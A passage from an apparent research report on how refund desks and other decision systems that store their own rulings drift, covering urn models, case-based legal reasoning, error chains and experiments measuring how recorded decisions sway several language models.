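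Suppose the refund desk draws three old cases at random and follows the majority. It approves if all three are approvals, which has probability *s*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*s*²(1 − *s*). Together these give:

$$f(s) = 3s^2 - 2s^3$$

When 60% of the stored decisions are approvals, the system approves 64.8% of the time, and when 40% are, it approves 35.2% of the time. Any lead therefore tends to grow. Pemantle shows that the share of approvals ends at 0 or 1 and cannot settle at one half.

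A real desk also reads the policy and the facts, so it makes sense to mix majority-following with an independent approval rate of one half:

$$p(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-w) + w\,(3s^2 - 2s^3)$$

Writing *x* for the distance from one half, *s* − ½, the gap that drives the share becomes:

$$p(s) - s = x\left(\tfrac{3}{2}w - 1 - 2wx^2\right)$$

If *w* is below 2/3, the bracket is always negative, and the share returns to one half from either side. Once *w* exceeds 2/3, the bracket is positive near the middle, so a small lead grows until the bracket reaches zero. That happens at two stable shares:

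$$s = \tfrac{1}{2} \pm \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{3w-2}{w}}$$

With a weight of 0.7 on precedent, the desk settles near either 31% or 69%, and with a weight of 0.8, it settles near either 15% or 85%. If a desk copies earlier decisions in proportion, early luck eventually fades at any weight below 1. If it follows the majority, early luck fades only when the policy and the facts carry more than a third of the weight.

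d'Amore and Ziccardi (2021), in *Phase Transition of the 3-Majority Dynamics with Uniform Communication Noise*, proved a matching threshold in a different setting. In their model, a fixed group of agents repeatedly update their opinions, each adopting the majority view among three others picked at random. Noise replaces each opinion an agent reads with a random one, with a fixed probability. If that probability is below one third, the group quickly reaches a lopsided split that lasts a long time. Above one third, the group soon loses any trace of which opinion began in the majority. The noise affects each opinion separately, whereas the refund model mixes in an independent decision at the end, but the balanced state becomes unstable at the same point.

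Which of the two outcomes a desk reaches depends on the rulings in its store at the start. If the store is nearly empty, the first few rulings can lead to either outcome. If the store starts with 500 staff rulings, 60% of them approvals, the desk will almost certainly settle on the lenient side.

A desk that copies in proportion and a desk that follows majorities can have the same feedback weight of 0.8, because the weight compares only all-approval records with all-denial records. Yet the first returns to 50%, while the second moves to either 15% or 85%. To tell them apart, researchers need to show the model mixed records. Two approvals and one denial should move the proportional desk a third as far from its middle rate as three approvals would, but should move the majority-following desk just as far as three approvals would. Self-consistency training also favours majority answers, and a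 later section examines whether it produces the same split.

Experiments with people suggest that influence alone does not necessarily lock in an early lead. Franchini describes studies by van de Rijt in which participants answered questions after seeing how many others had chosen each answer. A less appealing answer could lose its advantage even when the researchers gave it a false lead of about 110 to 10. Popularity can raise an answer's chances without raising them enough to maintain its current share. Franchini also describes a model by Gelastopoulos and colleagues in which an option gets an extra boost as soon as it becomes even slightly more popular than the other. A less appealing option can keep its majority if that boost is larger than its disadvantage at equal popularity.

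### A refund deadline that moves

Precedents can also shift a numerical limit. Suppose a written policy allows refund requests for 30 days after a stay. A guest writes on day 32, and the desk approves the request because it is only slightly late. Another guest writes on day 34, only two days later than a request the desk has already accepted. If each ruling extends the limit by two days, the limit reaches 60 days after 15 rulings, although no ruling departed much from the one before.

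Now suppose the desk gives the written text a weight *a* each time and the latest accepted limit the rest. If *L* is the limit after *k* rulings, the next one is:

$$L_{k+1} = 30a + (1-a)L_k + 2$$

The limit stops moving at 30 + 2/*a* days, where the pull of the text cancels the two-day stretch. It settles at 34 days if the text carries half the weight, and at 50 if the text carries a tenth. This is the earlier resting-point formula with *a* in place of 1 − *w* and two days in place of the bias. Any fixed weight on the text keeps the limit from growing forever, but if the weight is small, the limit settles far above the policy's 30 days.

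The deadline moves much faster than the approval rates did, because the desk compares each request only with its latest ruling. Even with a tenth of the weight on the text, after 15 rulings the deadline reaches about 46 days. Averaging over the store slows this considerably. A desk that ignored the text, started its store with the 30-day limit, and always allowed two days more than the average limit on file would allow about 45 days once it had 1,000 entries. A desk that always added two days to its latest ruling would by then allow more than 2,000 days. The averaging desk's limit never stops rising, but each step is smaller than the last.

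### What the model leaves out

Real systems retrieve old cases by similarity rather than at random, so a hot-water request mostly brings back hot-water cases. In a test by Yao and colleagues, a keyword search returned only near-copies of the request for 61 of 65 requests. A store of 1,000 cases may contain a dozen about hot water, and the effect of early luck among them fades only as more hot-water cases are added. Retrieval by similarity can also prevent old rulings from averaging out. A request on day 44 most closely resembles the stored one from day 42, so the search may give the desk the ruling that stretches the deadline furthest.

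The feedback weight also varies with the case. When Yao and colleagues changed the recorded decisions on near-copies of a request, DeepSeek's approval rate moved by 39.6 points. The rate moved by only 6.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero, when the old cases came from a different request under the same policy. Using one average weight can understate drift. Suppose half of the desk's requests have a weight of 0.8 and half have a weight of zero, each kind retrieves only its own cases, and both have the two-point bias. The first kind drifts by ten points and the second by two, an average of six. Putting the average weight of 0.4 into the formula gives only 3.3 points.

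Some models may have a weight slightly below zero, meaning they move away from their recorded decisions. For these models, the formula gives a drift smaller than the bias. The facts of old cases can also influence a model separately from the decisions recorded on them, and the formula has no term for that.

Finally, many stores discard old cases. If a store always holds 100 cases and each new ruling replaces one at random, the effect of early luck fades at a steady rate instead of ever more slowly. With a weight of 0.8, any imbalance halves about every 350 rulings. If a desk only copies, its share of approvals settles at a random level in a growing store. In a store of fixed size, either approvals or denials eventually disappear, usually within several thousand rulings for a store of 100, and the desk then gives the same answer every time.

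## Case-based reasoning: how following stored cases can change a rule

In the urn models in the previous section, every request was identical. Real requests differ in their facts, and a ruling on one set of facts can settle how a desk has to treat another set. Courts face the same situation. According to the philosopher Horty (2025), earlier decisions in the common law constrain later courts but leave them free to respond to new circumstances. The formal models that grew out of Horty's work can be used to check how much of that freedom is left after each ruling.

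### Factors, reasons and priorities

A shop's returns desk is a simpler example than a holiday-rental site. Suppose its decisions depend on only three facts. A receipt favours approval, while a late return and a used item each favour denial. Researchers in AI and law use the term "factor" for a relevant fact that favours one side.

*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes two models of what a ruling commits later decision-makers to. In the result model, a ruling establishes only that all the factors on the winning side, taken together, outweigh all the factors on the losing side. In the reason model, the decision-maker also states a reason, which may be just one of the winning factors, and that reason alone outweighs everything on the losing side. Under the reason model, if the returns desk approves a late return because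 the customer has a receipt, a receipt outweighs lateness in later cases.

The reason model comes from legal philosophy. *Do precedents create rules?* argues that they don't, because courts regularly distinguish a new case from an old one, which is hard to reconcile with the usual accounts of what rules do. On this view, a precedent records how the reasons balanced in one case, and later courts must treat that balance as correct.

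Liu and colleagues write a past case as its facts *s*, its stated reason *X* and its outcome. Let *Y* be any set of factors favouring the side that won, and *Y*′ any set favouring the side that lost. The case ranks *Y* above *Y*′ if:

$$X \subseteq Y \quad \text{and} \quad Y' \subseteq s$$

Any set of factors that includes the stated reason outranks any set drawn from the losing side's factors in that case. A store is consistent if it never ranks two sets of factors each above the other. The desk may give any ruling on a new request that keeps the store consistent. If only one outcome does so, the desk must choose it, and if both do, the request is open.

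One of their examples concerns trade secrets. A defendant obtained a secret by deceiving its owner. The owner had taken security measures but had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, and the information was available elsewhere. The court found for the owner because of the deception. If a later case has the same facts except the disclosure, the owner must win, because the deception has already outweighed both the disclosure and the availability elsewhere. If a defendant instead bribed an employee and the product could be reverse-engineered, either side could win, because no court has weighed those two facts against each other.

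A request can be open without being a close call, because the store determines whether it is open, while a close call depends on how the model behaves without a store. For example, a model that sees no precedents might deny every used item, even though nothing in the store requires it to.

### One permitted ruling can settle the next

Suppose the shop has one stored ruling, which approved a late return because the customer had a receipt. Another customer now returns a used item late, with a receipt. The stored ruling doesn't establish whether a receipt outweighs use, so the desk may approve or deny the return. It can't deny it for lateness alone, because the earlier ruling ranked a receipt above lateness.

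The next customer has a receipt and a used item but is on time. The desk could have decided this request either way too, until it ruled on the late one.

| Ruling on the late, used item | Ranking it adds | Used item returned on time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve because of the receipt | Receipt above late and used together | Desk must approve |
| Deny because of the use | Used above receipt | Desk must deny |
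| Deny because of lateness and use together | Late and used together above receipt | Still open |

The shop began with a rule like "approve returns with a receipt". After an approval, the working rule is to approve returns with a receipt even if the item is late and used. After a denial because of use, the rule has an exception for used items. Neither ruling was a mistake, and both were consistent with the only stored precedent, but the approval rate for on-time used items may have gone from 50% to either 100% or 0%.

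The result model gives the bottom row for any denial, because it counts every factor favoring the winning side as the reason. A ruling with a short reason applies to more later cases than one with a long reason. This matters for desks where a model writes a one-line justification for each decision. "Denied because used" will cover many more later requests than "denied because late and used", and the model may have picked the shorter wording only because it was shorter.

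The order of arrival matters too. Suppose the desk approves half of all open requests at random. If the late, used item arrives first, its owner has a 50% chance of approval. If the on-time used item arrives first, that chance falls to 25%. Half the time, the desk denies the on-time item, which means that use outranks a receipt, and it must then deny the late one as well. The other half of the time, the desk approves the on-time item. The late one then remains open, with a 50% chance of approval, because lateness and use might together outweigh a receipt even though neither does alone.

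Some rulings settle many more requests than others. If there are five possible objections to a return instead of two, and no cases are stored yet, there are 32 possible requests with a receipt, one for each combination of objections. Approving a return that has only one objection settles two of them, the return with that objection and the return with none. Approving a return with all five objections settles all 32. Denying that same return settles 16 requests if the stated reason is a single objection, and only one if the reason is all five together. Approving one request with many objections can do more to change a rule than approving dozens with few.

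### The limit in a consistent store

Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*, quote Horty and Bench-Capon's observation that "simply following a precedent rule can lead to a change in the law". They add that following a rule can take away a later decision-maker's freedom to distinguish a new case, but it cannot turn a case that had to go one way into a case that has to go the other way.

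Each new ruling adds rankings to the store and never removes any. Once the store ranks a receipt above lateness, the desk may not give a ruling that ranks lateness above a receipt, because that would make the store inconsistent. A request can therefore go from open to settled, but not from a required approval to a required denial.

The total change is limited because the store can settle each combination of factors only once, and ten factors can combine in only 1,024 ways. But in the reason model, a ruling that went one way by chance binds the desk permanently, as does every outcome that follows from it, whereas in the proportional urn an early imbalance shrinks as long as the feedback weight is below 1.

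The guarantee also depends on the store being consistent initially, and real stores may not be. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives a small example. One court finds for the owner of a trade secret who had taken security measures, although the owner had disclosed the secret and the product could be reverse-engineered. Another court finds against an owner who had taken the same measures and had also been deceived, even though the only fact favoring the other side was that the product could be reverse-engineered. The losing owner therefore had a stronger case than the winning one, with more facts in their favor and fewer against. If a new case combines all four facts, the two precedents require opposite outcomes.

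A refund desk run by a language model would quickly accumulate contradictory rulings. DeepSeek approved the hot-water request in three of six decisions, so a desk that stored them all would have a contradiction by the sixth. The ordinary cycle of retrieving and retaining cases doesn't check whether a new ruling is consistent with the old ones. Adding that check would be difficult because someone would first have to translate free-text complaints into factors.

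When precedents conflict in common law systems, the more recent decision of the higher court normally prevails. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, also formalise two exceptions. A precedent stops binding later courts if a court with the power to overrule it has done so. It also lacks force if the court decided it *per incuriam*, meaning without being aware of a binding precedent.

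In one of their examples, a new case has three relevant precedents, two for the plaintiff and one for the defendant. The highest court made one of the rulings for the plaintiff but later overruled it. A lower court then made the other, contrary to the highest court's new position. With both set aside, only the precedent for the defendant remains, whereas simply counting the precedents would have favored the plaintiff two to one.

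When all of a desk's entries come from the same model, none has the authority of a higher court, so only recency can resolve conflicts. If the latest ruling always wins, the model can reverse a settled outcome whenever it contradicts itself, and the limit no longer holds. Giving staff rulings priority over the model's would restore part of that limit, because the model could then change only what the staff had left open. The idea of a decision made in ignorance also applies when the search software fails to retrieve the relevant staff ruling. The model then rules without knowing about it, but the desk stores the result like any other.

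### When an expected ruling changes another outcome

In the shop example, the rule changed because the desk had a real choice. Some systems change even when each new ruling is exactly what the stored cases already predicted.

Case-based reasoning by abstract argumentation treats past cases as arguments and works out which ones survive. Researchers have used it to predict, among other things, whether bills will pass in the UK Parliament. The system starts from a default outcome, such as "not guilty", and ignores past cases that contain facts missing from the new one. Among the rest, a more detailed case attacks a less detailed one that had the opposite outcome, unless a case of intermediate detail already does so. An argument survives if nothing attacks it or if surviving arguments attack all of its attackers. The system gives the default outcome if the default survives, and the opposite outcome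 if it doesn't.

Paulino-Passos and Toni (2020), in *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*, illustrate a problem with this method using an invented legal system. Its store holds four cases:

- homicide: guilty
- homicide in self-defence: not guilty
- defamation: guilty
- defamation by a true allegation: not guilty

Two defendants, Ann and Ben, have each committed homicide in self-defence and defamed someone. Ben's allegation was true, but Ann has no such defence. In Ann's case, the self-defence acquittal defeats the homicide conviction, but nothing defeats the defamation conviction, so the system finds her guilty. In Ben's case, the two acquittals defeat both convictions, so the system keeps its default and finds him not guilty.

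Now suppose the court hears Ann's case first, convicts her as predicted and adds her case to the store. Her case contains homicide, self-defence and defamation, which makes it more detailed than the self-defence acquittal. It therefore attacks that acquittal, and since nothing in the store defeats Ann's case, the old homicide conviction applies again. The system now finds Ben guilty, although his defences have not changed.

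The court convicted Ann of defamation, but her stored case attaches the word "guilty" to all of the facts together, including her self-defence. The reason model would have recorded defamation as the reason. It would also have classed Ben's case as open, both before and after Ann's conviction, because no ruling had weighed two offences against two defences. The argumentation system has no category for open cases and must give every case an outcome, so it treats a prediction about an open question the same way as an outcome that the precedents require.

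A refund desk also has to answer every request, and it tends to store each request whole, with a single label. A guest might complain that the hot water failed for an hour and that the Wi-Fi was down all week. If the desk approves the request because of the Wi-Fi, the stored approval will also mention the hour without hot water. The search software may well retrieve that approval for the next guest who complains only about the hot water.

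### Adding only what the system already believed

Logicians have a name for the property that the argumentation system lacks. A system is cautiously monotonic if adding one of its own conclusions to its premises never costs it another conclusion. Writing *D* for the store and ⊢ for "leads the system to conclude", the condition is:

$$\text{if } D \vdash a \text{ and } D \vdash b, \text{ then } D \cup \{a\} \vdash b$$

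In Ben's case, *a* is Ann's conviction and *b* is Ben's acquittal. Paulino-Passos and Toni point out that if a system that learns from examples meets the condition, training it on its own answers leaves it unchanged. Cautious monotonicity therefore rules out drift through precedent in a system that always gives the same answer to the same question and stores only its own answers.

Copying the most similar past case, the simplest kind of case-based reasoning, also fails the test. Suppose the shop has approved a return on day 10 and denied one on day 40, and its desk copies the ruling from the closest day. The cut-off is then day 25, halfway between them. The desk approves a return on day 24 and stores the ruling. It would originally have denied a return on day 30, but that return is now six days from an approval and ten from the denial, so the desk approves and stores it too. It then approves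 a return on day 34 for the same reason, which moves the cut-off to day 37.

If the first three returns had instead come on days 26, 20 and 16, the desk would have denied all of them by the same method, and the cut-off would have moved to day 13. In the previous section, the deadline moved because the desk extended it by two days each time. Here the cut-off moves even though every ruling follows from the cases stored when the customer arrived. If returns arrive on random days between 10 and 40, the cut-off ends up at day 25 on average, so it doesn't drift in a particular direction. But in any one shop it typically settles about seven days earlier or later than that.

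Paulino-Passos and Toni repair the argumentation system by having it keep only surprising cases, meaning those it would have decided wrongly without storing them. It rebuilds its store starting from the least detailed cases. It adds the convictions for homicide and defamation because the default was "not guilty", then the two acquittals because the convictions would have led it to predict the opposite. It leaves out Ann's conviction, which it would have predicted anyway, and Ben keeps his acquittal. Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that this version is cautiously monotonic. The same filter would keep the shop's cut-off at day 25, because a ruling copied from the nearest case is never surprising and so would not be stored.

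The repair discards confirmations, so a rule that 200 rulings have followed looks the same as one that rests on a single ruling. Cautious monotonicity also does not make a system more accurate, and Paulino-Passos and Toni leave a comparison of accuracy to future work.

The analysis also assumes a deterministic system, which is a larger problem for a language model. If the store contains identical facts with opposite outcomes, the repaired system keeps the surprising outcome and drops the other. Suppose the default is denial, and a model denies a certain request 95% of the time. After 14 such requests, the model has more likely than not approved at least one. If it has approved one, the filter would keep that approval and discard the 13 denials. A method that stops drift in a deterministic system could therefore turn a model's rare mistakes into its rule, unless the desk first asked the model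 several times and stored only a stable answer.

### Choosing the order of cases

If a system's outcomes depend on the order of its cases, anyone who can choose when a case comes up can exploit it. Paulino-Passos and Toni tested this on 32 publicly available US trade-secret cases, each described by factors favouring the plaintiff or the defendant. They constructed two cases for an imaginary attorney who wants the plaintiff to win both. In each, the defendant knew that the information was confidential and sold an identical product, but the plaintiff had disclosed information during negotiations. One case had an additional factor favouring the defendant.

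The original argumentation system predicted that the plaintiff would win the case without the additional factor and lose the case with it. Once that predicted win was stored, the system predicted that the plaintiff would win the other case too. The attorney could therefore win both by bringing the easier case first, without offering any new argument. The repaired system predicted a win only in the easier case, whichever case came first.

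With only the 32 original cases, the two systems had produced the same network of arguments once the researchers removed cases that could not affect any outcome. An audit of the store would therefore have found no difference between a system open to manipulation and one that wasn't. The difference appeared only when the system's own prediction went into the store. The test is a constructed demonstration and does not show how often such pairs of cases occur in practice.

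At a refund desk, a guest with several complaints could act like the attorney by sending in the strongest one first. A professional host with a hundred apartments could do the same by choosing which disputes to settle privately and which to send to the desk. Either could do this without understanding the software, as long as they noticed that the desk tends to repeat its earlier decisions.

### Errors that pass from case to case

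The stored rulings so far have all been defensible, but a case-based system can also store a wrong solution and then build on it. The risk comes from adaptation, in which the system adjusts an old solution to fit a new problem. *Case Provenance* (Leake and Whitehead, 2007) argues that cases lose quality through long chains of unreliable adaptation, and that what a system learns may depend on the order in which its problems arrive.

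As a hypothetical example, suppose each adaptation preserves a correct solution 95% of the time, and errors never cancel. A solution ten adaptations away from a staff ruling is then correct about 60% of the time, and one twenty adaptations away about 36%.

Suppose a staff ruling covers a one-day fault, and eight requests come in about faults lasting two to nine days. If they arrive from shortest to longest, each solution is adapted from the one before, and the nine-day solution is eight adaptations away from the staff ruling. On average, about 80% of the eight solutions are correct. If the nine-day request arrives first, followed by the five-day request and then the rest, no solution needs to be more than two adaptations away from the staff ruling, and about 93% are correct.

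This comparison makes the second order look somewhat better than it is, because it assumes that adapting a one-day case to a nine-day fault is as reliable as adapting an eight-day case. A large adaptation probably goes wrong more often than a small one. A system that always retrieves the most similar case avoids large adaptations, but it produces longer chains.

Leake and Whitehead's remedy is to record each stored case's provenance, meaning the earlier cases it came from. In the chain that runs from shortest to longest, suppose a manager discovers that the four-day ruling was wrong. Correcting that entry still leaves five later rulings in the store that were derived from it. With a record of provenance, the desk can find those five and check them. Leake and Dial (2008), in *Using Case Provenance to Propagate Feedback to Cases and Adaptations*, spread feedback about a faulty case both to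 the cases it came from and to those that came from it. They also used provenance to judge the adaptation rules, since a rule that is repeatedly used to produce bad solutions is probably a bad rule.

A desk can use provenance to find the rulings that descend from a mistaken one, but those rulings aren't necessarily wrong. The five-day ruling may be correct even though the four-day ruling wasn't. The method also needs some reliable feedback, and a refund desk gets little. When feedback does arrive, provenance would help the desk apply it to related cases, which matters most if the desk learns about only a few of its errors. Ancestry is harder to trace when agents rewrite their cases into general lessons, a problem covered in the section on agent memory.

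Deleting cases is another way to limit what a store passes on, although the classic work on deletion aimed to stop large stores from slowing systems down. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering to Forget*, looked for cases that a system could drop without losing the ability to solve any problem. They call a case pivotal if no other case can solve the problem it came from, and auxiliary if some other case solves everything it solves. Their policy deletes auxiliary cases early and pivotal cases last.

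For a refund desk, such a policy could weaken feedback by removing near-duplicate cases. If twelve near-identical hot-water approvals shrink to one, a search that returns three cases can no longer return the same ruling three times. But the policy selects cases for deletion by the problems they can solve, regardless of who decided them. If a model's ruling applies to everything that an older staff ruling applies to, and a little more, the staff ruling counts as auxiliary and is deleted first. After enough rounds of deletion, the store might hold few of the rulings that its standard came from. To use deletion against drift, a desk would have to exempt its staff rulings.

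### Precedents that come from people

Precedent can still be a useful tool, and the best evidence for it comes from stores of cases that people filled. Chen and Zhang usually got better results with Case Law Grounding than with high-level rules. Their method is meant for decisions that depend on a community's own norms, such as which comments a forum should remove.

The study compared precedents with rules, using both people and language models to make the decisions, and measured how often those decisions agreed with the community's own. One likely reason precedents did better is that a guideline against "hostile" comments leaves each reader to work out what counts as hostile, while a handful of decided comments shows what this community considers hostile.

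That explanation also suggests why the result may not carry over to a desk that consults its own rulings. The precedents helped because they contained information about the community that the decision-maker lacked, and a model's own earlier guesses contain no such information. The study also didn't use new rulings as precedents for later ones. It therefore supports filling a store with a community's decisions, but it doesn't test how long the advantage lasts once a model's own rulings start to outnumber them.

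## How recorded decisions affect a language model's next ruling

Unlike the systems in the previous section, a language model at a refund desk has no fixed rules for using its stored cases. It reads the old cases alongside the policy and may give them a lot of weight, a little or none, so only experiments can show how much its earlier rulings change its later ones.

Language models can follow a precedent that states a legal rule. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The model played an appeals judge and received one earlier decision by the same court. In half of the versions, that decision required proof that the defendant had specifically directed his aid toward the crimes, which pointed to overturning the conviction; in the other half, it held that no such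 proof was necessary. GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas the federal judges tended to discount the precedent and favour the sympathetic defendant.

That precedent was a full judgment, so a model might follow it because the reasoning is persuasive. An entry in a refund desk's file may contain little more than the facts and a one-word decision.

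### Changing one word in the record

Yao and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the effect of the recorded word, APPROVE or DENY. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund policy, Apple's warranty and the US tax authority's rules for waiving penalties. With help from an AI assistant, they wrote 310 requests and kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. For each of these, they wrote three near-copies whose facts call for approval under the policy and three whose facts call for denial. DeepSeek then decided each request alongside one set of three near-copies, which were all marked APPROVE, all marked DENY or all left without a decision.

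Without any past cases, DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the time. The table gives its approval rates with them.

| Facts of the three past cases | All marked DENY | No decision shown | All marked APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Call for denial | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

Changing DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 33.6 percentage points in the first row and 44.6 in the second. The label effect is the average of the two, 39.1 points, which corresponds to a feedback weight of about 0.39. The effect was positive under all nine policies, and it was 53.7 points under six invented policies that DeepSeek could not have seen in training.

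Recorded decisions can evidently also sway DeepSeek on requests where it already leans one way. The effect was 41.5 points on the 41 requests that DeepSeek mostly decided one way in further testing, and 35.1 points on the other 24. But the experiment included only requests on which DeepSeek's first four decisions weren't all the same, so the results don't show what happens to requests with an obvious answer.

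The label effect stayed between 40.8 and 46.3 points whether the past cases appeared in a user's message, in one of DeepSeek's own earlier messages or as the output of a search tool. DeepSeek apparently gave no less weight to decisions that looked like its own. When it wrote out its reasoning before deciding, the effect under the invented policies fell from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

Yao and colleagues tested two instructions to discourage a model from copying old decisions. Without either, the label effect was 39.0 points. Warning the model that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly and that the written criteria decide lowered the effect to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on recorded decisions at all lowered the effect to 29.1 points. Oddly, the outright ban did less than the warning, though the estimates are too uncertain to establish a real difference. More than half of the effect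 remained with either instruction.

### The facts of old cases pull the other way

Past cases affected DeepSeek's rulings even when no decision was recorded on them. Surprisingly, it approved fewer requests when it saw strong claims beside them (34.6%) than when it saw weak ones (58.5%).

The hot-water request shows how this can happen. DeepSeek approved it in all six decisions where it appeared next to three weaker complaints, including one about a shower head that sprays slightly to one side. In one of those decisions, DeepSeek described the ten-minute showers as a listed amenity that did not function. When the request appeared next to three stronger complaints, including one about a winter stay with no hot water, DeepSeek approved it in none of six decisions and called the same showers a minor inconvenience.

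Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. In what they call discriminative inference, the model uses the strong claims to infer what the current request lacks, such as a total loss of water, and counts the absence against it even if the policy doesn't require a total loss. In contrast bias, strong claims raise the model's standard for approval, so a middling claim looks weak. Yao and colleagues cite a similar result by Chen, Liu and others, who found that models gave documents lower relevance scores after judging highly relevant ones.

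The results don't settle which explanation is right. Past cases with strong claims lowered approval by about 25 points compared with weak ones, both on requests that human annotators would approve and on requests they would deny. The gap was still 16.7 points when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. This fits the raised-bar explanation slightly better, because cases about a different problem reveal less about what the current request is missing. But those cases can still show the model what a strong claim under that policy looks like.

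When the recorded decisions are correct, the effect of the past cases' facts largely cancels the effect of their labels. DeepSeek approved 40.0% of requests when shown strong claims marked APPROVE and 32.1% when shown weak claims marked DENY, a gap of only 7.9 points. It approved 51.5% without past cases, so correctly decided cases of either kind made it stricter.

Mistaken rulings had much more influence, because their facts and labels push the model toward the same decision. DeepSeek approved 6.4% of requests next to strong claims marked DENY, and 76.7% next to weak claims marked APPROVE. This influence may be partly reasonable. If a company has refunded a guest for a crooked shower head, consistency seems to require a refund when the hot water runs out, but a refund for a stay with no water at all leaves the question open. The result model of precedent works in much the same way, but the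 comparison is loose because many of the near-copies depended on a different rule from the request.

A refund desk that stores its own rulings will accumulate close calls as well as clear cases. Hot-water complaints have similar facts, so the facts should create little contrast, but the recorded decision in a close call could easily have gone either way. For such entries, the 39-point label effect is probably a better guide to how they affect the next ruling than the 7.9-point gap.

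### How similar the old cases have to be

The label effect depended heavily on which past cases DeepSeek saw.

| Source of the three past cases | Label effect in DeepSeek |
|---|---|
| Near-copies of another request under the same policy | 6.3 points |
| Keyword search, with the request's own near-copies removed | 25.1 points |
| Near-copies of the request | 39.1 points |
| Near-copies that differ only on the disputed rule | 51.9 points |
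| Keyword search over the full store | 71.0 points |

DeepSeek mostly followed decisions on cases like the one it was deciding, rather than simply picking up a habit of writing APPROVE, since Yao and colleagues could not distinguish the first figure from zero. A refund desk's search software looks for exactly those cases. Agents that store their own work show a similar tendency, called experience-following, which is discussed in the next section.

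The keyword searches ran over a store of 780 cases whose recorded decisions matched their facts. When the researchers flipped every decision in the store, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points toward the flipped decisions. The shift was 15.6 points when the store held no near-copies of the request. Wrong rulings can therefore influence the next decision when an ordinary search retrieves them, even if nobody selected the cases for that purpose.

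The 24.9-point shift also hints that DeepSeek copies its past cases in proportion rather than following the majority, a difference that determines whether an early lead fades or locks in. When a search returns two approvals and one denial, flipping them produces one approval and two denials. A model that followed the majority would then shift by about 71 points, as much as if three denials had become three approvals. A model that copied in proportion would shift at least a third as far, or about 24 points. The measured shift is very close to 24 points, and the top of its 95% interval is only 37. But the researchers did not design the test to answer this question, and requests that return mixed cases may differ from the rest.

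### Differences between models

Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with three Claude models and three GPT models, the small, middle and large tiers of each family. The table gives two figures for each effect, the first from the original near-copies and the second from near-copies that differ only on the disputed rule. The facts effect is the change in approval when unlabelled strong claims replace unlabelled weak ones. An asterisk marks estimates that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

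| Model | Label effect (points) | Facts effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 / +51.9 | −23.8 / −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 / +31.3 | −22.1 / −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 / +23.1 | −27.2 / −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* / −3.6* | −19.0 / −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 / +36.4 | −19.5 / −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* / +2.3* | −12.8 / −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* / −7.9 | −27.2 / −41.0 |

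Four of the seven models followed the recorded decisions, and the small model in each family followed them most. The labels had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-6.1 Sol moved away from the labels with the second set of near-copies.

The facts of the past cases shifted GPT-6.1 Sol's decisions by 27 to 41 points, even though few of the requests can have been close calls for it. The researchers picked the requests because DeepSeek's decisions on them varied, whereas Sol gave the human annotators' answer in 94.9% of decisions without past cases. A label is unlikely to change a decision when a model already strongly favors one answer, but these shifts show that Sol's decisions were far from fixed. That makes the finding that it didn't follow the labels more convincing. Reasoning doesn't explain the whole difference between models either, because all six Claude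 and GPT models reasoned before answering and three of them still followed the labels.

A desk that runs on one of the large models could still make worse rulings because of its store of past decisions. When a search returned past cases with correct decisions, Claude Opus 5.5's agreement with the annotators was 19.7 points lower than without past cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol's was 15.4 points lower. Flipping every decision to the wrong one raised Opus's agreement by 12.0 points. The loss of accuracy doesn't come from the model repeating its earlier decisions, so it would not be precedent in the strict sense, and an auditor who looked only for copied rulings would miss it.

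Because models within each family differ, a company also can't rely on an old test after it changes models. A desk that moved from Claude Opus 5.5 to the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 would go from no detectable label effect to one of about 30 points, even with the same policy and store.

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

A refund desk might also process a batch of requests in one long conversation, which keeps the model's earlier verdicts in its context without any search. The experiment described earlier, in which twelve models judged code, forum comments and meals, tested this arrangement. In the main part, the researcher wrote the earlier verdicts, all of them accurate, and put 5, 10, 20 or 50 of them before the item to judge.

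The shift averaged about five percentage points, and the model's most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations tested. The shift was 13.5 points on items where a model's answers had varied most without any history, and 4.1 points on items where it had always given the same answer.

The direction of these shifts is less clear than their size. The experiment's score is the change in how often a model gives the most common answer in its history. A positive score should mean that the model moved toward its earlier verdicts, but the overall average was −5.4 points. The published analysis treats the minus sign as a move toward "no", and the claim of a bias toward denial in earlier sections depends on that interpretation.

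The detailed results suggest the opposite. One model rejected an angry comment all ten times in a fresh conversation, and accepted it all ten times after a run of mostly negative verdicts. The formula scores this change as −100 points, although the model moved toward "yes". In a separate test of word probabilities in two models, "yes" became more likely after both kinds of history.

The argument for drift depends heavily on which reading is right. The average score was −11.3 points after mostly "no" verdicts and +5.3 points after mostly "yes" verdicts. On the published reading, replacing a mostly "no" history with a mostly "yes" one raises the chance of "yes" by about 17 points. On the formula's reading, "yes" becomes 11.3 points likelier after mostly "no" verdicts and only 5.3 points likelier after mostly "yes" verdicts, so the same replacement lowers the chance of "yes" by about six points.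 The experiment is good evidence that earlier verdicts change later ones, but poor evidence that models repeat them or lean toward denial.

A model could well become more lenient after a run of rejections. Because the earlier verdicts were accurate, every rejected piece of code was bad, and the next piece may have looked better by comparison. The experiment can't separate the effect of the verdicts from the effect of the items. Yao and colleagues separated them by changing one and keeping the other.

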